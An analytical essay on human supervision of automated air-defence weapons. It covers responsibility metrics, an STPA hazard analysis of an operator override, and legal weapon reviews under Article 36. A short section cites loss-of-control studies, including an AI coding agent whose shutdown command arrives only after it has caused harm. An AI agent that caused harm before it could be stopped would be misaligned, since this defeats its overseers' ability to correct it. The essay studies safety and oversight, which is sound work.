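Sometimes an operator should add no judgement of their own to the machine's output. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an Israeli dairy where a sensor reports when a milk tank is empty and the operator then starts a cleaning cycle. Occasionally the sensor fails, and the operator flushes detergent into a full tank. The alerts were right about 99.98 per cent of the time, while operators estimated that they could correctly tell whether a tank was empty about 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator suspected a false alert, the chance that the tank was empty was 99.8 per cent.

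Ruining a tank cost about seven times as much as the delay caused by an unnecessary check. Given that ratio, the operator should always follow the alert, and the ResQu score is zero. Yet when the researchers described an accident to five members of staff, only the control-room operator thought the operator in the accident bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the two managers and the production-line worker gave similar ratings. Five people are too few for a general conclusion, but people could easily blame an air defence operator in the same way for approving a wrong shot on a reliable machine's advice.

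At those odds, checking a suspicious alert would be worthwhile for the dairy if a ruined tank cost more than about 440 times as much as a delay. Shooting down a helicopter could be that much worse than a short delay, unless the track might be a missile about to hit the ship. A low score is therefore not enough to decide whether a weapon needs an operator.

ResQu averages over many events, so it can't be used to assess what a crew did on a particular night. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added two measures for single events. One compares what a rational operator would have believed from all the information with what they would have believed from the machine's information alone and from their own alone. The closer the combined belief is to the one based on the machine's information alone, the smaller the human share of responsibility.

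The other score measures how reasonable the action was, given what the operator knew. It equals 1 for the action with the highest expected benefit and falls towards 0 as the chosen action gets worse. An operator who sensibly followed a convincing but false missile label could have a low share of the information and a reasonableness score of 1. Because the formula for reasonableness uses exponentials of the benefits, multiplying all the benefits by ten changes the score of any action except the best, even though the choice is the same. An inquiry would therefore need to agree on the scale before looking at the results.

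### A hazard analysis of AI in air and missile defence

Public hazard analyses of real weapons are scarce, but five students at the US Naval Postgraduate School published one for hypothetical AI aids. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) examines software that would identify threats, recommend responses and in some cases carry them out. It divides an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing whether the target was destroyed, and lists possible failures at each stage, including mistaking a friend for a threat, recommending a response too late and launching the wrong interceptor.

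They then worked through three scenarios. In the first, a crew facing a nuclear missile distrusts the AI's recommendation because it conflicts with their own procedures. In the second, a warship's AI has learned from earlier encounters that swarms of drones are harmless, and fails to recognise an attack. In the third, AI systems at two levels of command differ on which threats to engage. Eight of the 29 failure modes they identified involved the interaction between people and machines, including delayed decisions and mistrust of the AI.

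Cruz and colleagues treat the operator as both a safeguard and a source of failure. They conclude from their analysis of the engagement stage that future systems need a manual override option, but they also identify an operator's hesitation over conflicting recommendations as a way for the defence to fail. These positions are compatible, since an override can save a friendly aircraft and hesitation can lose a ship, but Cruz and colleagues do not estimate how often either would happen. They describe the risks as "unquantifiable" because the systems are hypothetical, and rate them from experience as low, moderate or high.

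One of those ratings lists user error as highly likely but minor in impact, "because the AI will be making the recommendations". This reverses the usual assumption by crediting the AI as a barrier against the operator's mistakes, while the manual override makes the operator a barrier against the AI's. Each can back up the other only if they fail for different reasons. In the warship scenario, both might fail for the same reason. An enemy could repeatedly send harmless drones until the AI learned to ignore them, and the crew, who had watched the same drones turn away each time, might well have learned to ignore them too.

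## Modelling the operator as a controller with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A fault tree can include any human failure an analyst thinks of, but it gives little help in finding those failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic method for finding them before anyone estimates their likelihood. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for complex systems that rely on software and people. In an STPA of the air defence gun, the operator is one of several controllers, and the analyst has to study what each one knows and does.

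### Accidents in which no part fails

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Under this model, accidents happen when the controls on a system do not keep it within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks, a controller lacks vital information, two controllers give conflicting commands, or the designers specified the wrong behaviour.

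The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed instructions, and the software did what its designers intended. A rule requiring human consent would not have prevented the launch, because the pilot had consented, though to firing the dummy.

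A safeguard can also contribute to an accident. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. To keep pilots from using reverse thrust in flight, its software disabled the system until sensors detected weight on both main landing gear legs and spinning wheels. The aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels slid on the water. Thomas points out that the software worked as designed, but it left the pilots without reverse thrust for nine seconds, and two people died.

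### The four steps

An STPA has four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.
3. They take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

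In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It chooses its commands according to its beliefs about what it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. A person's process model is their mental picture of the situation, which can be wrong because feedback is missing, late or misleading, or because the person misreads it. The results of the analysis become requirements for the design and for the people who use it.

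### The gun's losses, hazards and control structure

Suppose the gun protects a ship. The losses to prevent are deaths and injuries, damage to the ship, and the destruction of friendly aircraft. Two hazards could lead to them:

- **H-1:** The gun fires towards a friendly aircraft.
- **H-2:** The gun does not engage an incoming missile in time.

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Misclassifying a helicopter, which the earlier risk estimate treated as the hazard, is therefore only one possible cause of H-1. Another is that the software correctly labels a missile and fires at it while a helicopter is crossing the line of fire. The fault tree for the veto gun does not include this accident, because its top event happens only if the software mislabels the helicopter.

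H-2 also puts the harm from stopping a correct shot into the analysis from the beginning. The fault tree approach needed a second tree for it.

The control structure has four levels, which from top to bottom are the commander, the operator, the software and the gun. The commander chooses between approval and veto mode, sets the area in which the gun may fire, and assigns the crew. The commander receives reports from the operator and knows which friendly flights the ship is expecting. The operator approves shots in approval mode and can order the gun to hold fire in veto mode. The console shows the operator the radar tracks, the software's labels, the countdown, the mode and the state of the gun. The software aims and fires the gun using radar tracks, transponder replies and signals from the gun's mounting.

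Drawing the control structure can expose a flaw before any further analysis. Here the commander knows when helicopters are due, but the design doesn't pass the flight schedule to the operator, who has to decide whether a track is a helicopter. The operator therefore has authority over the shot without the information needed to use it well.

### Four ways an override can be unsafe

Suppose the override is a switch that makes the gun hold fire until the operator releases it. Like any command, this one can be unsafe in four ways.

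| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The operator does not order a hold when the gun is about to fire at a friendly helicopter | H-1 |
| Wrongly given | The operator orders a hold when an incoming missile is in range | H-2 |
| Too late | The operator orders a hold after the 8-second countdown, when the gun is already firing at the helicopter | H-1 |
| Ended too soon | The operator releases the hold while the helicopter is still in range and the software still labels it a missile | H-1 |

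The last form also covers a hold that lasts too long, such as one the operator leaves on after the helicopter has landed and a missile has appeared. This form applies only to commands that have a duration. If the console had separate "stop" and "resume" buttons instead of a switch, the analyst would record a hold that ended too soon as "resume" given too early.

Each entry describes the true situation, whatever the operator believes about it. Wrong beliefs come in at the next step, as causes.

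The software has its own list of unsafe actions, which includes starting a countdown on a friendly helicopter. Leveson and Thomas insist that an unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard might catch it, because in the worst case the safeguard will not work. The operator's veto is therefore no reason to remove an action from the software's list. Under the US military standard, by contrast, a programme can record a lower risk because of the veto and, for a critical hazard, skip the code analysis.

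### Why a competent operator might do the wrong thing

The analyst now works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The display, for example, might lead an operator to end a hold too soon. Suppose that, to reduce clutter, the console removes the missile symbol from a track while the hold is on. The symbol would also disappear if the software had reclassified the track as friendly. The operator sees a plain track, believes the software has corrected the classification, and releases the hold. The countdown starts again, perhaps after the operator has turned to something else.

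The switch itself could cause a hold to be given wrongly. If it stops the whole gun, an operator who correctly saves a helicopter also leaves the ship undefended against a missile arriving from another direction. A model that treats each track separately cannot represent a hold that is right for one track and wrong for another.

A hold may come too late because the operator has to telephone the command centre to ask whether a helicopter is due, is answering the radio, or is still checking the previous track. A faster operator would help a little, but the delay comes mostly from where the information is kept and how much work one person has.

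A correct hold can also have no effect. Suppose the software attaches the hold to a track number, the radar briefly loses the helicopter, and the software assigns a new number when the helicopter reappears. The hold does not carry over, and a new countdown begins. The operator ignores the countdown, believing the helicopter is already safe. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume an earlier command worked, especially when no feedback shows whether it did.

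### An accident in which everyone follows the rules

The most instructive case is an operator who fails to order a hold because they are wrong about which mode the gun is in. Suppose a helicopter returning to the ship has switched off its transponder, as its procedures require when an enemy might detect the signal. The gun's software labels a low track as a missile if it is heading for the ship and gives no friendly reply, as its designers specified. The commander, warned of an attack, switches the gun from approval to veto mode, as the rules allow. The console displays the new mode in small letters at the edge of the screen, as specified.

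The operator is watching the track and does not see the letters change. The operator correctly recognises the helicopter and withholds approval, as their training requires, but the gun fires eight seconds later.

Every part worked as specified and everyone followed their procedures. The operator made the right judgement and did nothing, but doing nothing was safe only in the previous mode. The accident came from the combination of the transponder procedure, the labelling rule, the mode change and the display. Testing each of them against its own specification would not reveal the danger of combining them.

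The event tree does not represent this accident well. The operator noticed the alert and judged the track correctly, so the tree's only remaining branch is whether they pressed the button in time. The 0.7 probability that they did came from the response times of operators who knew they had to respond. An analyst could add a branch for mode confusion, but STPA directs the analyst to look for it, because Leveson and Thomas list beliefs about modes among the possible causes. In Hawley's account, a similar mistake led to the launch of the missile that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003.

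### Requirements for supervision

Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. They ask what the controller must know to fulfil them, and then how it could find out. The gun's operator is responsible for stopping fire at friendly aircraft without leaving the ship exposed to missiles.

| What the operator must know | What the console should provide |
|---|---|
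| Which mode the gun is in | The mode beside every track, and an alarm that the operator must acknowledge before a change takes effect |
| Which track the gun will engage, and when | A countdown on each track, with the most urgent first |
| What the track is | The schedule of friendly flights, a camera image, and a transponder display that separates "no reply" from "not asked" |
| Whether a hold is working | Confirmation from the gun itself, with the software's label still visible |

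The distinction between "no reply" and "not asked" would matter. When the *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet, the sailors on watch did not know that their identification equipment was down. The hold should also apply to one track at a time and stay with the aircraft if its track number changes.

Staffing requirements follow from the operator's workload. An operator who needs 7 of the 8 seconds can handle only one new alert at a time, and should have no radio duties in veto mode. A second operator could take some of the tracks. If both can stop any shot directly, the response is faster, but each may assume that the other is dealing with the helicopter, so the crew needs a rule about who watches which track.

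Some requirements concern how the gun is used. The commander should select veto mode only while the flight schedule is reaching the operator, and should return to approval mode if the schedule stops arriving. Helicopter crews should not switch off their transponders within range of a gun in veto mode. The gun's manufacturer can't enforce this last requirement, because it depends on coordination between the ship and its aircraft.

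A new requirement can create a new hazard, so the analysts have to run the new design through the same steps. If a mode change takes effect only after the operator acknowledges it, a distracted operator could leave the gun in approval mode during a missile attack. The analysts might decide that the change should take effect without acknowledgement after three seconds of a loud alarm, which would reduce H-2 but weaken the protection against H-1.

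### The operator as part of the system

Before many autonomous weapons existed, British engineers were considering what role the human should have. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, describe one role as a "safety function", a person who stands by and intervenes when something goes wrong. They accept that this can work, but only if engineers can argue that the person will intervene reliably, an argument they say people often neglect. They warn against answering every hazard with "It's ok, the operator will prevent that".

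They are concerned that supervising a highly autonomous machine resembles running a nuclear or chemical plant more than flying an aircraft. Pilots are busy throughout a flight and keep practising their skills, whereas plant operators do very little for long periods, then have to intervene suddenly in a situation they may not understand. A gun operator in veto mode is in much the same position as the plant operator.

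Alexander and colleagues think a full system model makes the problem easier. An analyst no longer has to decide whether the operator is inside or outside the system, and can ask smaller questions about what each person or machine is responsible for and able to do. In the gun's case, "Will the operator catch the error?" becomes a set of questions about the mode display, the flight schedule, the radio and the switch. Engineers can change all four, whereas a low catch rate only shows that there is a problem.

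### Uses in military unmanned systems

Several teams have applied STPA to military drones, but they studied planning, flying and reconnaissance rather than the decision to fire. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021), funded by the US Army, comes closest to the gun's approval mode. It analyses a system in which software proposes plans for several drones and an operator approves or rejects them.

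They examined how an operator might approve a plan too late. A plan might become urgent after the software had sent it, with no alert to the operator. The software might revise its plans so often that the operator never finished assessing one. Or a plan might be sound when the operator approved it but out of date by the time the drones carried it out. The gun has a similar problem if a transponder reply arrives a second after the operator approves a shot. The approval then rests on old information, and the software should cancel it.

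Thomas (2024) uses the X-47B, an experimental naval drone, as an example of a system that both an autonomous controller and a remote operator can command. One unsafe action is to call off a landing when the drone is low on fuel, because it may not have enough for another attempt. Calling off a landing usually seems cautious, and an override on a weapon can likewise seem cautious but be unsafe in some circumstances.

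In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory analysed a proposed test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. Separate software would monitor the network's commands and alter any that risked a collision or took the aircraft out of its permitted area. A safety pilot on board could take control at any time. With the monitoring software, the design does not depend on a human noticing every error in time, but the analysts have more interactions to examine.

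In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared this kind of analysis with the behaviour of real operators. They studied a five-day course in which operators managed up to three drones. Automatic alerts were useful but sometimes came so fast that operators missed things or responded late. Operators swapping roles sometimes misjudged whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, which delayed tasks. Stensrud and colleagues recommended clearer displays of task status and authority, and training with more demanding scenarios. Their observations suggest that overload and confusion about authority are realistic causes to include in the gun's analysis.

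### When the human controller is too slow

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to study how people might lose control of AI systems. One factor is that a human controller may process information much more slowly than the AI. Such a controller can't wait for feedback and react to it, so they have to predict what the AI will do. Their predictions may be poor if the AI is complex.

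Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed an AI coding agent working inside a company that develops AI. One unsafe action is a command to shut the agent down that comes after it has done harm. This could happen because the person responsible recognises the danger but has to follow a slow decision procedure, or because the warning reaches them late. In both cases, the stop command works but comes too late to prevent the harm.

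The comparable delays for the gun are the call to the command centre and any rule requiring the operator to ask permission before holding fire. Removing them might make an 8-second veto usable, but no improvement to the console would be enough against a missile that leaves only 2 seconds. The commander's choice of mode would then be the last human decision that could affect the outcome, and it depends on a prediction about what will enter the area.

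### Three objections

The most serious objection to STPA is that it gives no probabilities. Under the US standard, an official has to accept a stated level of risk, which a list of unsafe actions does not provide. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings by likelihood or severity because they had no operational data and did not want to imply precision they lacked. This is reasonable for a study based on public documents, but a navy has to decide which problems to fix first.

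Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities make sense only for events that vary randomly, and that software and human errors do not. This goes too far for some operator tasks, because response times vary between attempts and a programme can measure how often its crews beat an 8-second countdown. The argument is stronger for errors caused by a misleading display, which can recur whenever the same conditions do. It is strongest for deliberate attacks. An analyst can ask how an enemy might fake a friendly transponder reply or block the hold command, but any estimate of how often they would do so could become worthless once the enemy learned that the attack worked.

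A second objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record the analysts' judgements so that others can check them. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for the fourth step. Thomas reports that it is more repeatable and often catches unknown flaws, but it has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach. Fault trees have a similar weakness. Different analysts may include different branches, and a precise figure at the top of the tree can make the omissions harder to notice.

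The lists can also be very long. Johnson and colleagues modelled their drone system at a high level, yet produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 further questions. Such questions are useful when engineers are still sketching a console, but shortly before a weapon enters service, a team may answer them carelessly just to clear the list. Analysts can keep the work manageable by starting with a simple control structure and tracing each scenario to a loss, so that scenarios involving deaths come first. This ordering still doesn't distinguish likely causes of death from unlikely ones.

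Supporters answer these complaints by pointing to what STPA finds. Leveson and Thomas state that in many comparisons it found every causal scenario that older methods did, and many more, in less time and for less money. But Leveson invented the method, and a longer list of scenarios is not in itself evidence of fewer accidents. The gun's analysis supports a more modest claim, since it revealed the mode problem, the hold lost when a track number changes, and the whole-gun switch, none of which appeared in the earlier trees, but did not indicate how often any of them would happen.

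### Combining the two kinds of model

Engineers often use STPA together with other methods. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and 17 of these modified it or combined it with another method. One paper combined it with fault trees, and another, on autonomous ships, added a technique for estimating human reliability.

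For the gun, analysts could use STPA to find the scenarios and then add those they can measure to the event tree. Suppose that, after a redesign, operators catch 90 per cent of the software's errors when they know which mode the gun is in, and none when they are wrong about the mode. If they are wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the overall catch rate is 85.5 per cent. The gun would then fire wrongly after 145 of every 1,000 errors instead of 100, an increase of almost half. A trial in which the gun never changed mode would show only the 90 per cent rate, so testers can also use the scenarios to decide what to include in trials.

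The arithmetic can in turn help set priorities. If trials showed mode confusion in only one case in 10,000, the programme might do better to spend its money on the flight schedule display. Where nobody can estimate a probability, as with a faked transponder reply, the scenario should remain a design requirement and a risk that the responsible official knows about.

STPA can also identify the conditions on which a measured catch rate depends. The 85.5 per cent rate might hold only if the flight schedule reaches the console, the operator has no other duties, and alerts come one at a time. If the programme records these conditions beside the figure, a commander who loses the flight schedule during an attack will know that the accepted risk no longer applies, and can switch to approval mode or keep friendly aircraft away.

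## What a legal review of a weapon may assume about its operator

A navy that buys the air defence gun usually needs a legal review as well as a safety analysis. Before anyone has fired the gun in war, the reviewer has to decide whether it would be lawful, so they have to assume something about the operator. International law requires most states to carry out this review but has no explicit rule on what the reviewer may assume.

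For a legal review, the example should involve a civilian aircraft, such as a helicopter taking workers to an oil platform, instead of the friendly military helicopter that worried the safety engineers. The rule of distinction protects civilians and civilian objects, so shooting down a friendly military helicopter by mistake, though a terrible accident, would not normally breach it. Suppose the gun's software mistakes 1 civilian aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, the same rate as for friendly aircraft, and the operator stops about half of the resulting engagements.

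### The duty in Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, calls this a gatekeeping role. The review should keep weapons that would always be unlawful off the battlefield and allow those that would sometimes be unlawful only with restrictions.

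A state that buys a weapon abroad has to do its own review rather than rely on the seller's. In Buchan's view, an existing weapon counts as new after a material change. A navy that had reviewed the gun only in approval mode would therefore probably have to review it again before adding a veto mode, because a person would no longer have to approve each shot.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but few are known to comply with Article 36. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, counted 12 to 15 states with a review mechanism, and a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites was still below 20. States keep most reviews secret, and no international body checks them.

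The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both review their weapons. Whether they must do so depends on customary international law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. Such law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has stated that Article 36 does not reflect customary law. Israel calls legal reviews the best way to make sure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a customary duty.

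Buchan finds it hard to show that Article 36 has become customary international law. So many states have joined the treaty that there is little practice outside it to examine, a difficulty lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Most of the states that have joined also seem not to do the reviews. The ICRC derives a duty to review weapons from Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan accepts this argument in part. He thinks common Article 1 obliges every state to check a weapon against IHL before fielding it, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study and covers all international law, including human rights law.

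The reviewer judges the weapon in its normal or expected use. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, quoted by Boulanin, a state need not analyse every possible misuse, because "almost any weapon can be misused in ways that would be prohibited".

### The steps of a review

The ICRC published a guide to legal reviews in 2006. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported in 2019 that an update was on the way, but Buchan's 2026 article still relies on the original edition. As Boulanin sets it out, the guide has three steps:

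1. The reviewer checks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as one does for blinding lasers.
2. If none does, the reviewer applies the general rules. These prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that strike military targets and civilians without distinction, and weapons expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. For autonomous weapons, Boulanin adds the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
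3. If no treaty or customary rule is relevant, the reviewer turns to the Martens Clause, a provision that leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

At the last step, some lawyers treat the Martens Clause as a test that a weapon can fail, but Buchan sees it as an aid to interpreting other rules and believes state practice supports this view.

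The gun passes the first step because IHL does not specifically prohibit guns that choose their own targets. It also passes most of the second step because it fires ordinary ammunition at missiles over the sea. The remaining question is whether the navy can direct it at missiles and keep it from hitting civilian aircraft.

There is no agreed failure rate below which a weapon passes legal review. Boulanin and colleagues raise the case of a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time, and reviewers told them that whether this is acceptable depends on the circumstances. Some participants in the debate would compare the machine with a human doing the same job, while others think people should tolerate fewer failures from a machine. A reviewer of the gun also has to choose whether to judge the software alone, which would fire at 1 civilian aircraft in 1,000, or the software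 with its operator, which would fire at about 1 in 2,000.

### Three places for the operator

A reviewer can treat human intervention as part of the weapon or method under review, require it as a condition of approval, or judge the machine without it.

Boulanin and colleagues think a state should review an autonomous weapon both as a weapon and as a method of warfare, which includes the procedures for using it, because autonomy changes how armed forces can lawfully use the weapon. What the reviewer examines also depends on who can apply the law, which is disputed. If only people can apply it, the reviewer asks how the weapon's design helps or hinders them. If a machine may apply it, the reviewer tests whether the machine can distinguish targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions. The Netherlands has taken a similar position on the rules for conducting attacks. If the reviewer is not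 satisfied that the armed forces can follow those rules when using the weapon, the state should reject it or limit its use.

In its 2017 discussion paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the British organisation Article 36 proposed that reviewers examine how long the weapon can run, how many times it can apply force, whether it reports enough for a commander to judge if it should continue, and whether the commander can switch it off or change its settings. The organisation also wants a new legal duty of human control, because without one it sees no specific basis for requiring reviewers to ask these questions. Boulanin and colleagues find more of a basis in existing law. They think the reviewer should consider the rules on attacks, because design choices largely determine whether a user can follow those rules.

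The definitions of a weapon and a method of warfare can leave the operator's console or routine out of a legal review. Buchan counts sensors and software as part of a weapon system if they are critical to enabling an attack. The approval gun's console meets this test because the gun can't fire without it. The veto gun's console might not, because the gun can attack without it, so the reviewer could leave out the equipment on which civilian aircraft depend. Reviewing "veto mode with a supervisor" as a method of warfare would include the console. But Buchan defines a method as the general way of using a weapon, excluding the troops' detailed tactics and drills, so the review might still leave out the crew's routine.

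One argument for leaving the operator out of a legal review is that the rules on conducting attacks do not necessarily determine whether a weapon is lawful. Boulanin and colleagues attribute this view to the United States and the legal scholars Schmitt and Thurnher. Most weapons can be used well or badly, and the user has the duty to use them lawfully, so the reviewer presumes that troops will follow the law. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that this division of responsibility works for autonomous weapons, because designers fix part of the targeting decision long before an attack and may leave the user little to decide.

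The other argument is that IHL requires competent and reasonable analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. Eric Jensen and Carolyn Sharp describe this view in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, citing Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). A reviewer who agreed could approve a gun with nobody at the console if it were accurate enough. Jensen and Sharp still want states to build in a way for people to intervene, in case something happens that the software cannot interpret.

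### Conditions, and Buchan's armed vehicle

Making human intervention a condition of approval is a compromise between these positions. Reviewers told Boulanin and colleagues that "yellow-lighted" approvals, which allow a weapon only under stated conditions, have become more common, notably for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's 2006 guide recommends writing such conditions into the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. Australian reviewers can find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations.

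Buchan illustrates this with an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and engages targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist so they deploy it only where it can comply with the rule of distinction.

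A commander can use this checklist because it refers to things anyone can observe, such as the forecast, the map and the speedometer. Designers could enforce part of it with a speed limiter. Buchan quotes the jurist Marco Sassòli, who noted that a weapon may be lawful only with specific instructions or with "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". The checklist leaves a gap because rain may start after the vehicle has set off. Someone then has to notice and call the vehicle back, so even a condition about the weather can depend on human intervention.

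Buchan also suggests that when experts can't show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer might allow it only for defence, only in stable environments, or only under direct human control the whole time it is deployed. If no such condition is possible or adequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

For the gun, "the operator must pay attention" would be a poor condition because a commander could not check it. A better one would require short watches and a dedicated operator with no radio duties, and would allow veto mode only while the console is receiving the schedule of civilian and friendly flights. The commander can verify each of these requirements and knows what to do when one is not met. The strictest condition would limit the gun to approval mode, and engineers could enforce it by removing veto mode.

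A reviewer's conditions help only if the people who use the weapon know about them. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting at which several participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the circumstances for which a reviewer had approved a weapon, including the command and control arrangements. A captain who plans to have one operator watch two guns would then see that the reviewer had not considered this arrangement, and could ask for legal advice or a new review.

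### Is an inattentive operator misusing the weapon?

Suppose the gun's operator has sat through three quiet weeks in which every alert was a drill or a real threat. The software then labels a civilian helicopter a missile, and the operator glances at the symbol, assumes it is right, and lets the countdown run. The reviewer should have taken this behavior into account if it is part of normal or expected use, but could have ignored it if it is misuse. Article 36 does not define misuse, and Buchan notes that the drafters left the article's key terms undefined.

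The case for treating an operator's failure to check as misuse starts from how states treat other weapons. A lawyer who reviews a rifle doesn't assume that soldiers will fire without looking. Similarly, the navy's instructions tell the operator to check every track, so an operator who doesn't check isn't following them. If reviewers had to allow for every lapse, few weapons would pass, because almost all of them depend on someone paying attention. The law also addresses carelessness by requiring armed forces to train their personnel, making commanders responsible for supervising them, and providing commanders with legal advisers. On this view, a review that assumes a competent operator assumes only what the law already requires.

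The opposing argument depends on the word "expected". A navy that knows operators often miss errors after a system has performed reliably for a long time should expect them to do so, whatever its instructions require. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation experiments did the task as instructed but missed most of the errors made by a consistently reliable monitor. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had followed its rules and training. Boulanin calls automation bias well known and says it can lead an operator to attack the wrong target. He wants reviewers to establish the weapon's relationship with its operator. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for limits on robotic weapons, similarly calls for designers to draw on the psychology of human reasoning.

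The comparison with a rifle is also weaker than it looks. A soldier who stops paying attention usually stops firing, but the veto gun fires unless its operator intervenes. The operator's inattention therefore helps cause the gun to hit the wrong thing, and the gun's reliability makes that inattention more likely.

Overload is even harder to describe as misuse, because navies buy automatic guns to deal with many missiles at once. An operator with five tracks and 8 seconds is in the situation the gun was built for. A reviewer who assumed one track at a time would not be assessing the gun in its intended use.

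"Misuse" fits best when someone does something the navy forbids and has taken reasonable steps to prevent, such as leaving the console or disabling the alarm. Expected use includes the mistakes that trained operators make at a predictable rate on a normal watch while trying to follow the drill. Understaffing can count as either. If a captain once gives the operator a second job against the conditions of approval, that is misuse by the captain. If ships are routinely short of sailors and captains do this every month, the navy should expect it, and the reviewer should test the gun with an operator who has two jobs.

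### The evidence a reviewer should demand

The choice can change the result of a review. Suppose that over the gun's service life, 2,000 civilian aircraft come within range while it is in veto mode, and the software starts a countdown on about two of them. If attentive operators stop 90 per cent of these engagements, the gun will fire at an average of 0.2 civilian aircraft. If operators on ordinary watches stop only half, the average will be one. A reviewer who treats inattention as misuse would use the lower figure.

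| | If inattention is misuse | If inattention is expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the trial | Alert, and aware that they are being tested | Ordinary crews on normal watches, with no warning of when errors will come |
| Workload | Within the limits in the operating manual | The number of tracks the gun is likely to face |
| Main result | Whether an operator can stop the gun in time | How often operators do stop it |
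| Training records | Strong evidence | Evidence that operators know the drill, but not that they catch errors |

Boulanin lists several things to establish through testing that matter on both readings. Trained operators should be able to understand the system, get traceable feedback on its status, and switch functions off or override its decisions. He also lists whether the consequences of "accidental misuse" are foreseeable. By that standard, a reviewer who classed inattention as misuse would still have to find out what the gun does when nobody intervenes.

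An easier first step is for the reviewer to judge the gun as if its operator never acted. If the navy will use veto mode only in a closed area of sea where no civilian aircraft fly, the gun may be lawful without any intervention. The operator is then an additional protection, and the question of misuse matters much less. If the gun would be lawful only because the operator stops half of its errors, the approval depends on that figure, and the reviewer should insist on a realistic trial.

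Not every state has the money or expertise for such trials. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states consider the manufacturer's or exporting country's documents sufficient, while others, and the ICRC, recommend independent information. A manufacturer's figure for operator performance is especially hard to apply to another country's crews. The software will classify a track the same way on any ship, but the buyer's crews may have less training, longer watches and a different language on the screen.

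Computer simulation reduces the cost of testing the software, but it is less useful for learning how a bored operator behaves three weeks into a patrol. UNIDIR's *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) contains realistic air, land and naval scenarios with questions about compliance with IHL, and reviewers could adapt some of them for trials with crews. Boulanin and colleagues asked states to explain which human factors they think testing should cover.

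### Every possible strike, judged in advance

The ICRC proposed a stricter approach in an October 2025 position paper, updated in March 2026. Its argument depends on counting each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, because nobody has to act after that. People must make the legal assessment, and activation is the last moment at which they are sure to be involved. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but it cites a landmine treaty under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

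The ICRC wants users to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes such as a civilian ship entering the area. It thinks this is possible only with strict limits on where the weapon operates, for how long and against what targets. It considers missiles and warships much safer to target than a truck that soldiers have borrowed, because a missile will still be a military objective an hour later and the truck may not be.

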